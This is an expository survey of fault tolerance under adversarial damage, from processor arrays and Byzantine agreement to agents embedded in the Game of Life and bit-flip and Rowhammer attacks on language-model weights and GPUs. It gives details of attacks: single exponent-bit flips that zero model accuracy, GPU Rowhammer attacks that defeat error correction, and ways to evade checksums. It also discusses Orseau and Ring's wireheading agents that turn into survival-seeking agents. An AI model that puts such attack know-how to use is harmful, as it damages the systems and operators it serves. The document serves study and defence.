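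Random faults do far less harm than chosen ones. Cole and colleagues report that a square array can still route messages when up to 29% of its processors have failed at random, and that later work raised this limit to about 40%. An adversary can cut the same array into small squares by disabling 2% of its processors. An earlier version of Cole and colleagues' work, *Multi-scale self-simulation*, announced that the array can emulate an intact one with constant slowdown when each processor fails with some fixed probability. But Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2004 that the proof had apparently not been published.

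In *Computing with Faulty Arrays* (1992), Aumann and Ben-Or designed an array that readjusts its emulation when components fail during the run, although Cole and colleagues describe those failures as random. Each processor has to do the work of many virtual ones to keep the slowdown constant.

Some other networks tolerate more faults chosen by an adversary than a square array of the same size. A butterfly is a network of several levels in which each node has four connections, some leading to distant positions in the next level. In *On the Fault Tolerance of Some Popular Bounded-Degree Networks*, Leighton, Maggs and Sitaraman (1998) proved that a butterfly with n nodes in total and n^(1−ε) faults can still emulate an intact one with constant slowdown. A square array with n processors tolerates only about √n faults.

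### Agreement among almost all processors

A corrupted processor that sends false messages, possibly different ones to different neighbours, is harder to handle than one that has stopped working. In the Byzantine agreement problem, which allows this kind of corruption, every processor starts with a value and all correct processors must settle on the same one. If the correct processors all start with the same value, they must settle on that value.

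In 1982, Danny Dolev proved that agreement is possible only if the number of corrupted processors is less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of processors whose failure disconnects it. A large square grid has connectivity 4, so two corrupted processors are too many. When every processor has a fixed number of neighbours, an adversary can always surround one by corrupting that many processors.

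In a network of bounded degree, t corrupted processors can always isolate a number of correct ones proportional to t. Dwork, Peleg and colleagues (1988), in *Fault Tolerance in Networks of Bounded Degree*, therefore asked only for almost-everywhere agreement, which does not require the isolated processors to agree. They aimed to leave out few others.

One method lets two distant processors communicate as if they were directly connected. The sender spreads copies of its message to a large set of processors, which pass them along separate paths to a second set around the receiver. The receiver collects the copies and takes the majority value, which is correct if the adversary controls only a small share of the paths. Any agreement method designed for a fully connected network can then run over these simulated connections.

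On a butterfly with n nodes, this works for up to about n/log n corrupted processors, apart from a constant factor, and loses on the order of t log t correct ones. Dwork and colleagues reduce the loss to order t by adding five more connections per node and letting every processor repeatedly adopt the majority value of its neighbours. In the resulting network, if w correct processors hold the wrong value and t are corrupted, at most

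(w + t)/2

correct processors hold it after the next vote, as long as w + t is a small enough share of the network. With t = 1,000 and w = 9,000, the bound falls to 5,000, then 3,000, 2,000 and 1,500, and continues toward 1,000. The corrupted processors can be the same ones in every round, and the adversary may choose them.

Eli Upfal later raised the number of corrupted processors a network can tolerate to a fixed fraction of the total, still with a constant number of connections per processor. But his method requires computation that grows exponentially with the network's size. Bafna and Minzer (2025), in *Constant Degree Networks for Almost-Everywhere Reliable Transmission*, removed this obstacle and so solved the main problem that Dwork and colleagues had left open. In their networks, the total work for one message grows only as a power of the logarithm of the network's size. If an adversary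 corrupts a fraction ε of all connections, it cuts off at most a fraction Cε^c of the processors, where C and c are positive constants.

Their construction replaces each node of a large network with a "cloud", a small network that acts as that node. To send a message, the members of one cloud pass copies to a neighbouring cloud, whose members spread them among themselves. If the adversary controls only a small part of a cloud, most of the other members agree on what the simulated node has received. Gács's colonies also combine many unreliable parts into a single, more reliable one, but the clouds mainly reduce the number of connections per node.

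Bafna and Minzer start with a network in which the number of connections per node grows as a power of log n. Replacing the nodes with clouds reduces this number to a power of log log n, and another round reduces it to a power of log log log n. In the last round, they use Upfal's network for the clouds. These clouds have at most about log log n members, so the amount of computation stays small even with a method that scales exponentially in their size.

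Processors in these networks need routes through the whole network, whereas each cell in a cellular automaton follows the same short rule and has no information about its position. According to *Fully Distributed Byzantine Agreement in Sparse Networks*, a major drawback of the earlier protocols, including Upfal's, is that the designer has to build knowledge of the global layout into every node. The repeated majority vote is the exception, since it uses only neighbouring values.

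### What makes expanders stronger

Upfal's network is an expander, a network whose expansion α stays above a fixed positive number as the network grows, while each node keeps a constant number of connections. On a grid, a block of k by k cells has only 4k outside neighbours, so, unlike in an expander, isolating a larger block takes fewer corruptions per cell. Dwork and colleagues proved that in almost every network where each node has five randomly chosen neighbours, every small enough set has at least twice as many outside neighbours as members. Isolating 10,000 nodes of a large enough network then takes at least 20,000 corruptions, compared with 400 on the square grid.

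Good expanders also make local voting effective. In a suitable expander, most connections from any small set of nodes lead out of the set, so when a small set is wrong, few nodes have mostly wrong neighbours. On a grid, by contrast, nearly every cell in a large square of wrong cells has only wrong neighbours.

The guarantee for McCann's expander memory depends only on the number of faults per step, not on where they occur. In a memory of a million cells, an adversary may corrupt any 13,671 cells at every step, whether the same ones or different ones, and more than 98% of the cells will still hold the right bit. Toom's rule on a torus of the same size fails if the adversary can corrupt two cells at every step.

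### Why expanders do not fit into space with short wires

Physical space limits how densely a machine can be wired. Suppose a plane divides the N nodes of an expander in half. Because of the expansion, a number of wires proportional to N must cross the plane. If each wire has a fixed thickness, the cross-section needs an area proportional to N. The machine must therefore be at least on the order of N^(1/2) wide, whereas a three-dimensional grid of N cells is only on the order of N^(1/3) wide.

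Kolmogorov and Barzdin proved that this estimate is right, and that random networks are the hardest to fit. Gromov and Guth (2011), in *Generalizations of the Kolmogorov-Barzdin Embedding Estimates*, explain that any network with a fixed number of connections per node fits into a ball of radius order N^(1/2), and that an expander needs a volume of at least order N^(3/2). In d dimensions, a radius of order N^(1/(d−1)) is enough, as *Thick Embeddings of Graphs into Symmetric Spaces via Coarse Geometry* (2021) proves in full. On a flat sheet with a bounded number of layers, the width would therefore grow in proportion to N.

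The wires fill nearly all this volume. Since their number is proportional to N, their average length must be at least of order N^(1/2). Ignoring constant factors, a machine with a million nodes needs a volume of a billion cells and wires about 1,000 cells long. A signal that moves one cell per step takes about 1,000 steps to reach the next node.

If such a wire consists of relay cells, the adversary can corrupt the whole wire by controlling any one of them. It can separate the two halves of the expander by controlling the relays where the wires cross the dividing plane. If the expander occupies V cells, including the relays, this takes on the order of V^(2/3) cells, the same as a flat wall through a three-dimensional grid of V cells. For a billion cells, that is about a million. The wall has to be large only relative to the expander's N nodes.

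## Can an agent survive inside a cellular automaton under attack?

In the theorems so far, a designer chooses the rule and usually the starting state of every cell. An agent inside the automaton chooses neither. It is a pattern of cells that must keep itself intact beside cells it does not control.

### Agents made of cells

The usual mathematical model of an agent separates it from its environment. The agent sends actions and receives observations through a fixed channel, and nothing in the environment can change its memory or program. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an idealised learner with unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) sets out to prove that AIXI fails in certain ways as a model of an agent that is part of its world.

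*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes such an agent, called Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as everything around her. Emmy can't treat herself as indivisible, and some dangers come from inside her, such as a subsystem that grows powerful and pursues a different goal.

A cellular automaton is a useful toy world for this problem because its rule treats the agent's cells like any others. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* also gives a practical reason to study agents without a protected boundary: agents may emerge in systems where nobody designed how they connect to the rest of the world.

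Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define the best agent for such a world. Let h be the history of the agent's states so far and s its next state. The value of a history is

V(h) = Σₛ ρ(s | h) · [γₜ u(hs) + V(hs)],

where hs is the history with s added, ρ is the probability that the environment produces s, u is the utility of the longer history, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the starting pattern of at most l bits that has the highest value. The formula has no separate term for the agent's decisions, because the environment computes them along with everything else.

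One example is a pattern in Conway's Game of Life whose utility is 1 as long as one part, its "heart", stays intact. Patterns that move in from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may soon disappear. This definition doesn't specify how to find the best pattern or how long it would last.

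### Forged memories

An agent without a protected boundary may not be able to trust its own memory. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study environments that can rewrite an agent's memory but not its program. They prove three theorems:

1. An agent can detect some forgeries. If its memory contains an action that its program would not have chosen, the memory is false.
2. An environment can make forgeries that this check misses, and their number can grow in proportion to time. For example, it lets the agent act for 100 steps, erases the last 50 from memory, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again. Every remembered action is still one the agent would have chosen. After 1,000 rounds, the agent has acted 100,000 times and remembers 50,000 steps.
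3. In some environments, a random agent does better than every deterministic one. Suppose the environment keeps resetting the memory to the same content and rewards only actions that differ from the agent's second action. A deterministic agent repeats that action forever and earns nothing, while an agent that tosses a coin between two actions earns a reward about half the time.

With a trustworthy clock, the agent could detect the missing steps in the second example. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment could still deceive an agent that seeks rewards or correct predictions infinitely often, because the agent's behaviour eventually becomes predictable enough to forge. They expect an agent that seeks knowledge to be harder to deceive because its actions stay unpredictable. Encrypting the memory does not always work, because in some environments the agent cannot write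 to its memory.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite an agent's program. They consider an agent that can set its own reward signal to the maximum. It then can't gain any more reward but can still lose its program, so under certain conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. They argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. If an action seems to delete its program for a step, the agent never tries that action again, so it never learns whether the danger has passed.

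These results are bleak partly because there is no limit on how much the environment can corrupt. In Gács's automaton, a majority vote among colonies can correct one whose contents are false, but if an adversary can rewrite an agent's whole memory at once, the agent has nothing to check it against.

### One stray cell

In the Game of Life, each cell's next state depends on its current state and its eight nearest neighbours. A 1 stays 1 if two or three of its neighbours are 1, and a 0 becomes 1 if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five 1s that moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

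Randall Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, sorted the possible disturbances around a glider into those that destroy it and those it survives as a glider. A single stray 1 can be enough to destroy it. Here the glider is heading south-east, towards the stray cell:

```
time 0     time 1     time 2     time 3     time 4     time 5
. 1 . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
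. . 1 .    1 . 1 .    . . 1 .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
1 1 1 .    . 1 1 .    1 . . 1    . . . 1    . . 1 .    . . . .
. . . .    . 1 1 .    . 1 1 .    . 1 1 .    . . 1 .    . . . .
. . . 1    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
```

The stray cell disappears at once, but it adds an extra 1 to the glider's next state, and by time 5 nothing is left.

The effect depends on where the stray cell is. The ring of cells two places outside the glider's 3 by 3 box has 24 positions. In 15 of them, a lone 1 vanishes without affecting the glider. In the other nine, all to the south or east, a lone 1 changes the glider's next state, so the glider is most exposed in the direction it is moving.

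It also can't survive losing a cell. If one of the five 1s at time 0 turns to 0, with no stray cell nearby, the other four turn into a small stable group or four blinking rows of three cells, or they disappear.

### Can a small pattern control a large grid?

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asks whether a pattern can control the rest of the grid as well as survive. In the paper's example, you choose the starting states in one 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ corner of a 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ grid. All other cells start at random, and you do not see them in advance. Can you choose the corner so that the whole grid looks like a giant smiling face after 10⁶⁰ steps?

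The corner contains only one cell in 10²⁰. Flint suggests that an artificial intelligence built from Life cells might succeed by growing, sensing its surroundings and acting on them. The essay also proposes that any pattern that controls a region much larger than itself must work by recognisably AI-like perception, cognition and action.

No pattern can succeed in all surroundings. Richard Kennaway pointed out that the opposite corner might contain the same pattern turned by 180 degrees, with empty space between them. The grid would then keep this symmetry forever, so it could never become a smiling face, which lacks that symmetry. Charlie Steiner made a similar point about a rival pattern built to draw a frown. Flint therefore changed the goal to success in at least 99% of random surroundings.

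Large rivals are very rare in random surroundings. Oscar Cunningham estimated that a given pattern of n cells should appear somewhere in a random area of A cells if n is below log₂ A. For Flint's grid, log₂ A is about 199, so every pattern that fits into a 14 by 14 square should appear by chance, but probably nothing large enough to be intelligent will.

### Clearing the debris

The main obstacle is debris. Life hobbyists expect the random region to settle quickly into "ash", a scatter of small stable or blinking patterns. Before a pattern can draw a face, it has to remove the ash, and anything it sends out to do this may create more. When Cunningham fired gliders at ash along twenty neighbouring lanes, the collisions produced more debris than they destroyed, and the debris grew back towards the source of the gliders.

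Narrower paths had worked better in *Life inside the game of life*, a thread on a hobbyists' forum. One participant fired a glider along a single lane every 200 steps. On average, it took about 20 gliders to extend the path by one cell, and some runs cleared 10,000 cells. Firing every 100 steps did not seem to work. Some stable patterns, called eaters, absorb gliders and can block the path. An attempt to widen the path by alternating between two lanes failed.

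At 20 gliders per cell of path, each advance takes 4,000 steps. Flint's deadline allows one step per cell of the grid, so a single machine would be far too slow even if every advance cleared a hundred cells. The pattern would have to copy itself and clear many places at once. A contributor to the thread noted that the cleaning doesn't have to work every time, because the number of copies still grows on average if the cleaning fails less than half the time.

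A commenter called JBlack strongly expected that no starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life withstands random surroundings, but thought other universal automata might be less fragile. A contributor to *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI* knew of no impermeable wall in Life, and noted that barriers of eaters stop only a few kinds of collision. Dave Greene later told Flint that experiments up to October 2021 had made a cleaning mechanism look much more likely, perhaps one reliable enough to succeed more than 99% of the time, but added that the technology was not yet entirely proven.

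Building the face would be much easier on an empty grid. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes how 15 gliders can construct any pattern that can be built from gliders. The method grew out of mathematician Adam Goucher's suggestion to store the blueprint in the distance between a glider and the machine that reads it. A blueprint of n bits then needs a distance of about 2ⁿ cells. Flint's grid is 10³⁰ cells across, which is enough for about 100 bits, but the glider would have to travel that distance without hitting debris.

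### Would the pattern have to be intelligent?

Several commenters doubted that controlling the grid requires intelligence inside it. The user itaibn argued that ash looks statistically the same everywhere, so a single cleaning strategy would work across the whole grid. Finding the strategy might take great ingenuity, but the designer could then build it into the starting pattern. Richard Ngo added that random surroundings make it hard to keep an AI running, so anyone who solved that problem could probably build a much simpler machine that draws the face. Vanessa Kosoy would call something an AI only if it also had to learn the automaton's rule or detect patterns in its starting state.

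Flint answered that matter in our universe is also fairly uniform on large scales, yet rearranging it seems to require something like an AI. But Flint also counted trees and bacteria among the things that start small and reshape their surroundings, and had almost called the proposal "the life hypothesis". Including trees and bacteria makes the proposal more plausible but weakens its connection with intelligence.

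Paul Christiano objected that Life lacks two important features of our physics, reversibility and conservation laws. Under a reversible rule, Flint's task is impossible, as a count shows:

1. Suppose the grid has M cells and you choose the states of m of them. The rest can start in 2^(M−m) ways.
2. A reversible rule never merges two configurations, so these starts lead to 2^(M−m) different results.
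3. If the goal fixes the states of s cells, only 2^(M−s) configurations meet it.
4. Success in 99% of cases therefore requires 2^(M−s) to be at least 0.99 × 2^(M−m), which means that s cannot exceed m.

With Flint's numbers, the corner could fix at most one cell in 10²⁰. An agent in a reversible world therefore needs surroundings that are already orderly, such as mostly empty space. This limit doesn't apply to Conway's Game of Life, because many configurations can lead to the same one.

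### Patterns that regrow

Patterns can repair themselves much better when researchers choose the rule as well. *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020) used a neural network with about 8,000 parameters as the rule. Each cell holds 16 numbers, four of which give its colour and opacity. At every step, each cell reads the 3 by 3 block around it and updates with probability ½, so the pattern doesn't depend on a common clock. The researchers trained the network until a single cell grew into a chosen picture, such as a lizard.

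In some early versions, the picture kept growing or fell apart when the automaton ran for more steps than in training. When the network was also trained on patterns it had already grown, some with circular patches erased, the resulting automata regrew missing parts much more reliably.

Erasing a patch is a mild attack because it happens only once, leaves blank cells instead of misleading ones, and lets every cell follow the rule afterwards.

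Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2021) tried a stronger attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*. They attacked an automaton whose cells form a handwritten digit and exchange signals until they all classify it as the same digit. They left its rule unchanged, trained a second rule for adversarial cells, and scattered a small share of these cells among the originals. The adversarial cells could make the others classify every digit as an eight.

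In the theorems' terms, these are permanent faults at random places, whose values the adversary chooses. The uncorrupted cells followed their rule correctly throughout, but that learned rule relied on signals from neighbours, which allowed a few corrupted cells to influence cells far away.

In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata Using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues looked for moving patterns that withstand collisions. They used Lenia, a smooth relative of Life whose cells hold real numbers, and added obstacles in which nothing can grow. Their search set increasingly distant targets and adjusted both the rule and the starting pattern to reach them. It found compact patterns that deform when they hit an obstacle, then recover their shape and keep moving. These patterns are closer to a surviving agent than a glider is, but the search had adapted the rule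 to them.

Flint made the same distinction about the regrowing pictures, whose designers optimise the rule instead of a construction within it.

### When the rule is given

Gács's theorems also depend on choosing the rule. Life is universal, so a large enough pattern could simulate Gács's automaton, with a block of Life cells for each simulated cell. But the theorems would not apply to the simulation, because they assume that faults can't change the rule. In Life, the simulated rule would be encoded only in the states of the cells, so a fault could permanently destroy a block's copy of it, and the debris could spread to neighbouring blocks. To use the theorems, a designer would first need blocks that rebuild themselves in the presence of debris, which is close to the unsolved problem in Flint's question.

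Gács's higher-level cells are also patterns, but the underlying rule contains the instructions for repairing them. An embedded agent has to find a similar means of repair in whatever physics it is given. Orseau and Ring note that our universe lets intelligent agents last, "partly thanks to our protective skulls", but nobody has yet built an equivalent of the skull in Life.

The theorems and Flint's question also concern different threats. In Flint's question, the surroundings start out random, but every cell then follows the rule. The theorems allow faults at every step, but most of them assume the designer sets every cell at the start.

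Even a perfectly reliable automaton would not protect an agent from events that follow the rule. Pippenger and McCann's four-dimensional automaton uses Toom's rule to protect a Game of Life computation from faults. If its starting configuration contains the glider and the stray cell in the diagram, it will reproduce all five steps, including the collision that destroys the glider, because the collision is part of the correct computation that error correction preserves.

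If the user's program in Gács's automaton contains a subsystem of the kind that worries Demski and Garrabrant, the automaton repairs that subsystem as faithfully as the rest. An adversary who gets a harmful program into the starting configuration does not need to corrupt any cells afterwards, and the repair rules will undo random damage that might otherwise have stopped the program.

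## How do present AI systems fare when an attacker alters their hardware?

Present AI systems tolerate a good deal of random damage to their memory, but one well-placed flipped bit can make a model useless. A large language model produces text through a long series of matrix multiplications. The matrices hold billions of numbers, called weights, which come from training and usually take up 8 or 16 bits each. An ordinary model doesn't check its weights, so without other protection, a flipped bit stays flipped until the operator loads a fresh copy.

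The harm from flipping a bit depends partly on the bit's position within the number. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.5 in a common 16-bit format. Flipping the last bit changes the weight to 0.500488, flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5, and flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to 32,768.

### Random flips

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit per trial in three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights. They ran thirteen kinds of test, from multiple-choice questions to programming. Averaged over the three models, accuracy never fell by more than about 5 percentage points.

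Later calculations often reduce the effect of an error. Accuracy stayed stable when a bit flip hit an intermediate result in an early or middle layer, and fell consistently only for flips in the last three or four layers, after which little processing remains. A wrong intermediate result also directly affects only one pass through the model, while a wrong weight affects every later pass. On one programming test, flips in intermediate results at the start of a run lowered average accuracy from 42.4% to 40.2%, and flips in weights lowered it to 38.2%.

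Larger amounts of random damage are often harmless too, but not always. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 trials in which they flipped three in every 10,000 bits of OPT-125M, a small language model. Perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, stayed near normal in most trials, but it exceeded 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. *SANAI* (2026) tested higher random error rates, starting at 1%, and every unprotected language model did no better than guessing at any of them.

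These rates describe damage done once, while the fault rates for Toom's rule apply at every step. Repeated damage is harder to withstand, but the rule keeps repairing it.

### Chosen flips

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) compared random bit flips with flips chosen by an attacker in the image classifier ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights. A hundred random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Thirteen chosen flips, out of 93 million bits, lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

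Language models were no safer. Guo and colleagues tested seven, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. The models scored between 53% and 77%, but in each one the researchers found a single bit that reduced accuracy to zero when flipped. These are the worst results of three runs, measured on 100 questions each. When the researchers could alter only 8-bit weights, one flip was usually enough, but one model needed five.

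A search of the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B found 38 bits where a single flip could push the model's score below 25%. The model has about 130 billion bits, so a random flip has about a 3 in 10 billion chance of hitting one of the 38. There may be many more dangerous bits, because the search kept only its 100 best candidates and excluded flips that would give a weight an unusually large value.

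Most of these experiments simulate bit flips in software. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar's *GPUHammer* (2025) produced them in a real graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. It used Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid access to one row of memory cells disturbs bits in nearby rows. On an NVIDIA A6000 card with error correction switched off, the researchers found eight bits they could flip. Two of these could each hit the top exponent bit of a weight. Flipping either one alone reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%. Two others hit low-order bits and had almost no effect.

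The choice of weight mattered less than the position of the flipped bit within it. The researchers moved the flip to a randomly chosen weight on each attempt, and within eight attempts accuracy had fallen on average by more than 99% of its original value.

Vulnerability also differs between models. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used five methods to select 64 bits each in three language models, then flipped each bit on its own. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half, and 63 reduced Llama-2-7B's by between a tenth and a half. Llama-2 scores only 47% when intact, so it would lose slightly less than half its accuracy even if it were reduced to guessing, which makes the two results closer than they look. The same method found no bit in Gemma-2-2B that reduced accuracy by as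 much as a tenth when flipped, but another method found five.

Keeping a model's weights secret may not protect it if it is built on a public model. Wang and colleagues took the 64 bit positions they had found in Llama-2 and flipped them in three image-and-text models built on it, without searching again. Each flip reduced each model's accuracy by at least half.

Some of the damaged models are easy to spot because they give the same output, such as a line break, for most inputs. Someone who checks only accuracy can miss this. At least 14 flips in Llama-2 made it give one answer to more than half the questions while reducing its accuracy by less than a tenth.

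### Why one weight can matter so much

Random damage rarely makes a model collapse, and Liu and Chen traced some of the collapses to single flipped bits. In the cases they examined, the damaged weights all multiplied the same input, which reached a value of about 6 while its neighbours stayed roughly between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight by ΔW changes the immediate output by x · ΔW, where x is the weight's input, so the same flip had about thirty times as much immediate effect there as elsewhere.

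Their defence mixes the inputs before the multiplication and adjusts the weights to compensate. If Q is a rotation, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity matrix, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The product is unchanged apart from rounding, but a large input no longer depends on one row of weights. A value of 6 spread evenly over 1,024 inputs contributes 6/√1,024, or about 0.19, to each.

With this defence, Liu and Chen saw no collapse in 1,000 random trials on the models they tested. An attacker who knew the defence needed thousands of flips to reproduce the effect of one particular flip in the original model. The defence made text generation take 0.5% to 9.8% longer on four models. However, the attacker in these tests could alter only the weights of the matrix multiplications, not the data the defence uses.

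*SANAI* stores the check bits of an error-correcting code inside the weights. With this protection, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still answered 83.8% of the questions on a science test correctly at a random error rate of 6%.

### Silent corruption during training

Hardware faults can damage a model even without an attacker. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns wrong results without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that in large training runs, it usually comes from hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after long use.

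Training reduces the loss, which measures the model's prediction errors. The loss is the standard measure of progress, but it may not reveal hardware errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that the loss could stay similar while the weights drifted away from their correct values. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) reported visible effects in other cases: brief jumps in the loss, invalid numbers that spread through the calculation, and lasting changes to the weights.

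One proposed method checks each update for signs of corruption and repeats the last training step if it finds any. This worked in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The method suits transient faults, since a chip with a lasting defect may repeat the mistake.

Repeating only the most vulnerable calculations takes less time than repeating all of them. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrainSDC* that faults caused lasting deviations when they hit the calculation of how strongly each word should draw on the others. In the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, a fault's location mattered less than the size of the numbers involved. Their protection repeats the vulnerable calculation, monitors the signal between layers and rescales the numbers in the backward pass. It kept the training of two small models close to a fault-free run and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running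 time.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with each block of data. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied NVIDIA workstation cards that appear to use 8 check bits for every 128 bits of data. The code corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two. If three or more flip, it may change the block to another wrong value without warning.

This is ample protection against rare, independent flips. If each of the 136 bits in a block flips with probability ε between corrections, the probability of two flips in the same block is about 9,180ε². At ε = 10⁻⁹, a 48-gigabyte memory has about 400 flips, but the chance that any two share a block is about one in 36,000. The code squares the error rate, as each level of Gács's automaton does, but it has only one level.

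*GPUThor* increased the number of flips until this protection failed. With error correction switched off, the attack produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of card. In the memory tested, 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three. If the same number of flips had landed at random, about 340 blocks would have had two. The flips were therefore dense enough to defeat the code without the attacker aiming two at the same block.

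With error correction switched on, the A6000 suffered a detectable but uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one makes the card unusable until it is reset. The researchers also gained full control of the host computer by corrupting the tables that map a program's addresses to physical memory. The corresponding attack on Gács's automaton would corrupt a colony's addresses instead of its stored information.

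The attacker must be able to run programs on the card. The attack caused no flips in the high-bandwidth memory tested, a type common in data-centre GPUs. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA now advises users to watch for errors and unexpected resets, review how cards are shared, and keep error correction on without treating it as a complete defence. On the A6000, error correction takes up about 6% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

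These cards also have a limited defence against permanent faults. After an uncorrectable error, the card replaces the affected row of memory with a spare at the next reset. A card counts as defective after nine such errors in one bank or 512 in the whole memory.

### Checksums and repeated calculations

Error-correcting memory doesn't detect mistakes in arithmetic, but checksums can. Here a matrix product has the sums of its rows and columns written alongside:

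```
1 2     5 6      19  22 |  41
3 4  ×  7 8  =   43  50 |  93
                 --------
                 62  72
```

A computer can obtain these sums without using the product. Adding the rows of the first matrix gives (4, 6), and multiplying this by the second matrix gives the column sums, (62, 72). Multiplying the first matrix by the sum of the second matrix's columns gives the row sums. If a fault changes 43 to 47, the sums of the product's first column and second row are both 4 too high. The wrong entry is where that column and row meet, and subtracting 4 corrects it. For n by n matrices, ordinary multiplication takes on the order of n³ operations, while the checks take on the order of n².

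Two errors in the same column can cancel in the column's sum but still change two row sums. An adversary can evade both checks by changing four entries at the corners of a rectangle by +4, −4, −4 and +4. Checksums also fail to detect a wrong weight if the computer uses it for both the product and the sums.

Repeating the whole calculation covers a wider range of arithmetic errors. Two copies can reveal a disagreement, and with three, the two correct copies can outvote a wrong one, as in von Neumann's circuits. But all three will be wrong if they read the same damaged weights. *ReaLM* (2025) rates redundancy as good at detecting and recovering from errors but inefficient in its use of hardware. It rates checksums as equally capable and more efficient. As a compromise, Huang and colleagues suggest that the model generate only the first piece of its answer twice, because errors there affect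 everything that follows.

Enclosures that detect intrusion protect against an attacker with physical access. When sensors register an attempt to open or drill through the case, the device erases its secret keys. This protection works only if the attacker has to cross the enclosure and the sensors and erasing circuit still work during the attack. Rowhammer bypasses the enclosure because the attacker only needs to run a program.

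### Circuits that erase themselves

Cryptographers have designed circuits that protect secrets even if an attacker can alter wires inside them. Such a circuit can carry each bit on two wires, with 01 for 0 and 10 for 1. Changing one wire gives 00 or 11, neither of which represents a bit. If every later gate turns an invalid input into an invalid output, the error spreads until it wipes the memory. A self-repairing automaton must instead stop errors from spreading.

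In this example, an attacker who changes both wires can reverse the bit unnoticed, so a secure design needs a stronger code and a limit on the number of changes. In *Private Circuits II*, Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2006) allow the attacker to alter a bounded number of wires anywhere in the circuit in each clock cycle, with no limit on the total. Earlier designs needed part of the circuit to stay free from tampering. The 2006 circuit erases all data in its memory when it detects serious tampering.

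Because this bound is fixed, it covers a smaller share of the circuit as the circuit grows. Dachman-Soled and Kalai, in *Securing Circuits against Constant-Rate Tampering*, instead let the attacker alter a constant fraction of the wires by setting them to 0 or 1 or reversing them. In exchange, the circuit may leak some secret information, but the number of leaked bits grows only logarithmically. The tolerable fraction is constant for circuits with one output bit and shrinks in proportion to 1/k for circuits with k output bits.

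Both designs give up availability. An attacker who wants to steal a secret, such as a key or a model's weights, gains little, but one who wants to stop the computation can do so by triggering the erasure. Error-correcting memory already has this weakness on a small scale. Each uncorrectable error in *GPUThor* stopped the card, and recovery in a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes.

*Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation*, by Genkin, Ishai and colleagues, describes circuits that also protect the result of a computation. An attacker may add a fixed value to every wire, and the circuit will still either give the right output or reveal the attack, provided the attacker can't alter a small decoder.

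### What the attacker must not touch

The table compares these defences with Gács's automaton.

| Design | Damage within its budget | Guarantee | What must stay intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | one flipped bit per block | correct data | the correcting circuit |
| Three copies and a vote | any errors in one copy | correct result | the voter and any shared data |
| Row and column checksums | one wrong entry per product | correct product | the original matrices and the checking circuit |
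| Ishai and colleagues | a bounded number of wires per cycle | secrecy | all wires beyond the budget |
| Dachman-Soled and Kalai | a constant fraction of wires | secrecy, apart from a small leak | all wires beyond the budget |
| Gács's automaton | random faults in any cell, at a low rate | correct data and computation | the rule |

The budget for error-correcting memory resembles the one for isolated bursts, because it limits the flips in each block but allows any number of blocks to have one flip. Three flips in the same block are enough to exceed what the code can correct or reliably detect, even if the rest of the memory has no errors.

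In the circuits of Ishai and colleagues, an adversary can tamper with a limited number of places in every cycle and chooses which ones. An adversary with the same kind of limit can destroy the data stored by Toom's rule by corrupting two cells per step. The circuits can withstand such an attack because they have to keep the data secret but don't have to preserve it.

None of the AI models in these experiments ran on a self-repairing automaton like Gács's. Their systems do have successive levels of repair: the memory corrects single bit flips, the card replaces damaged memory rows, and the training program can rerun a step that went wrong. If those fail, the operator has to reload the weights from an undamaged copy or replace the card. Gács's automaton builds its higher levels of repair from the same fault-prone cells as the lowest level, while an AI system depends on people and equipment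 outside the damaged machine.
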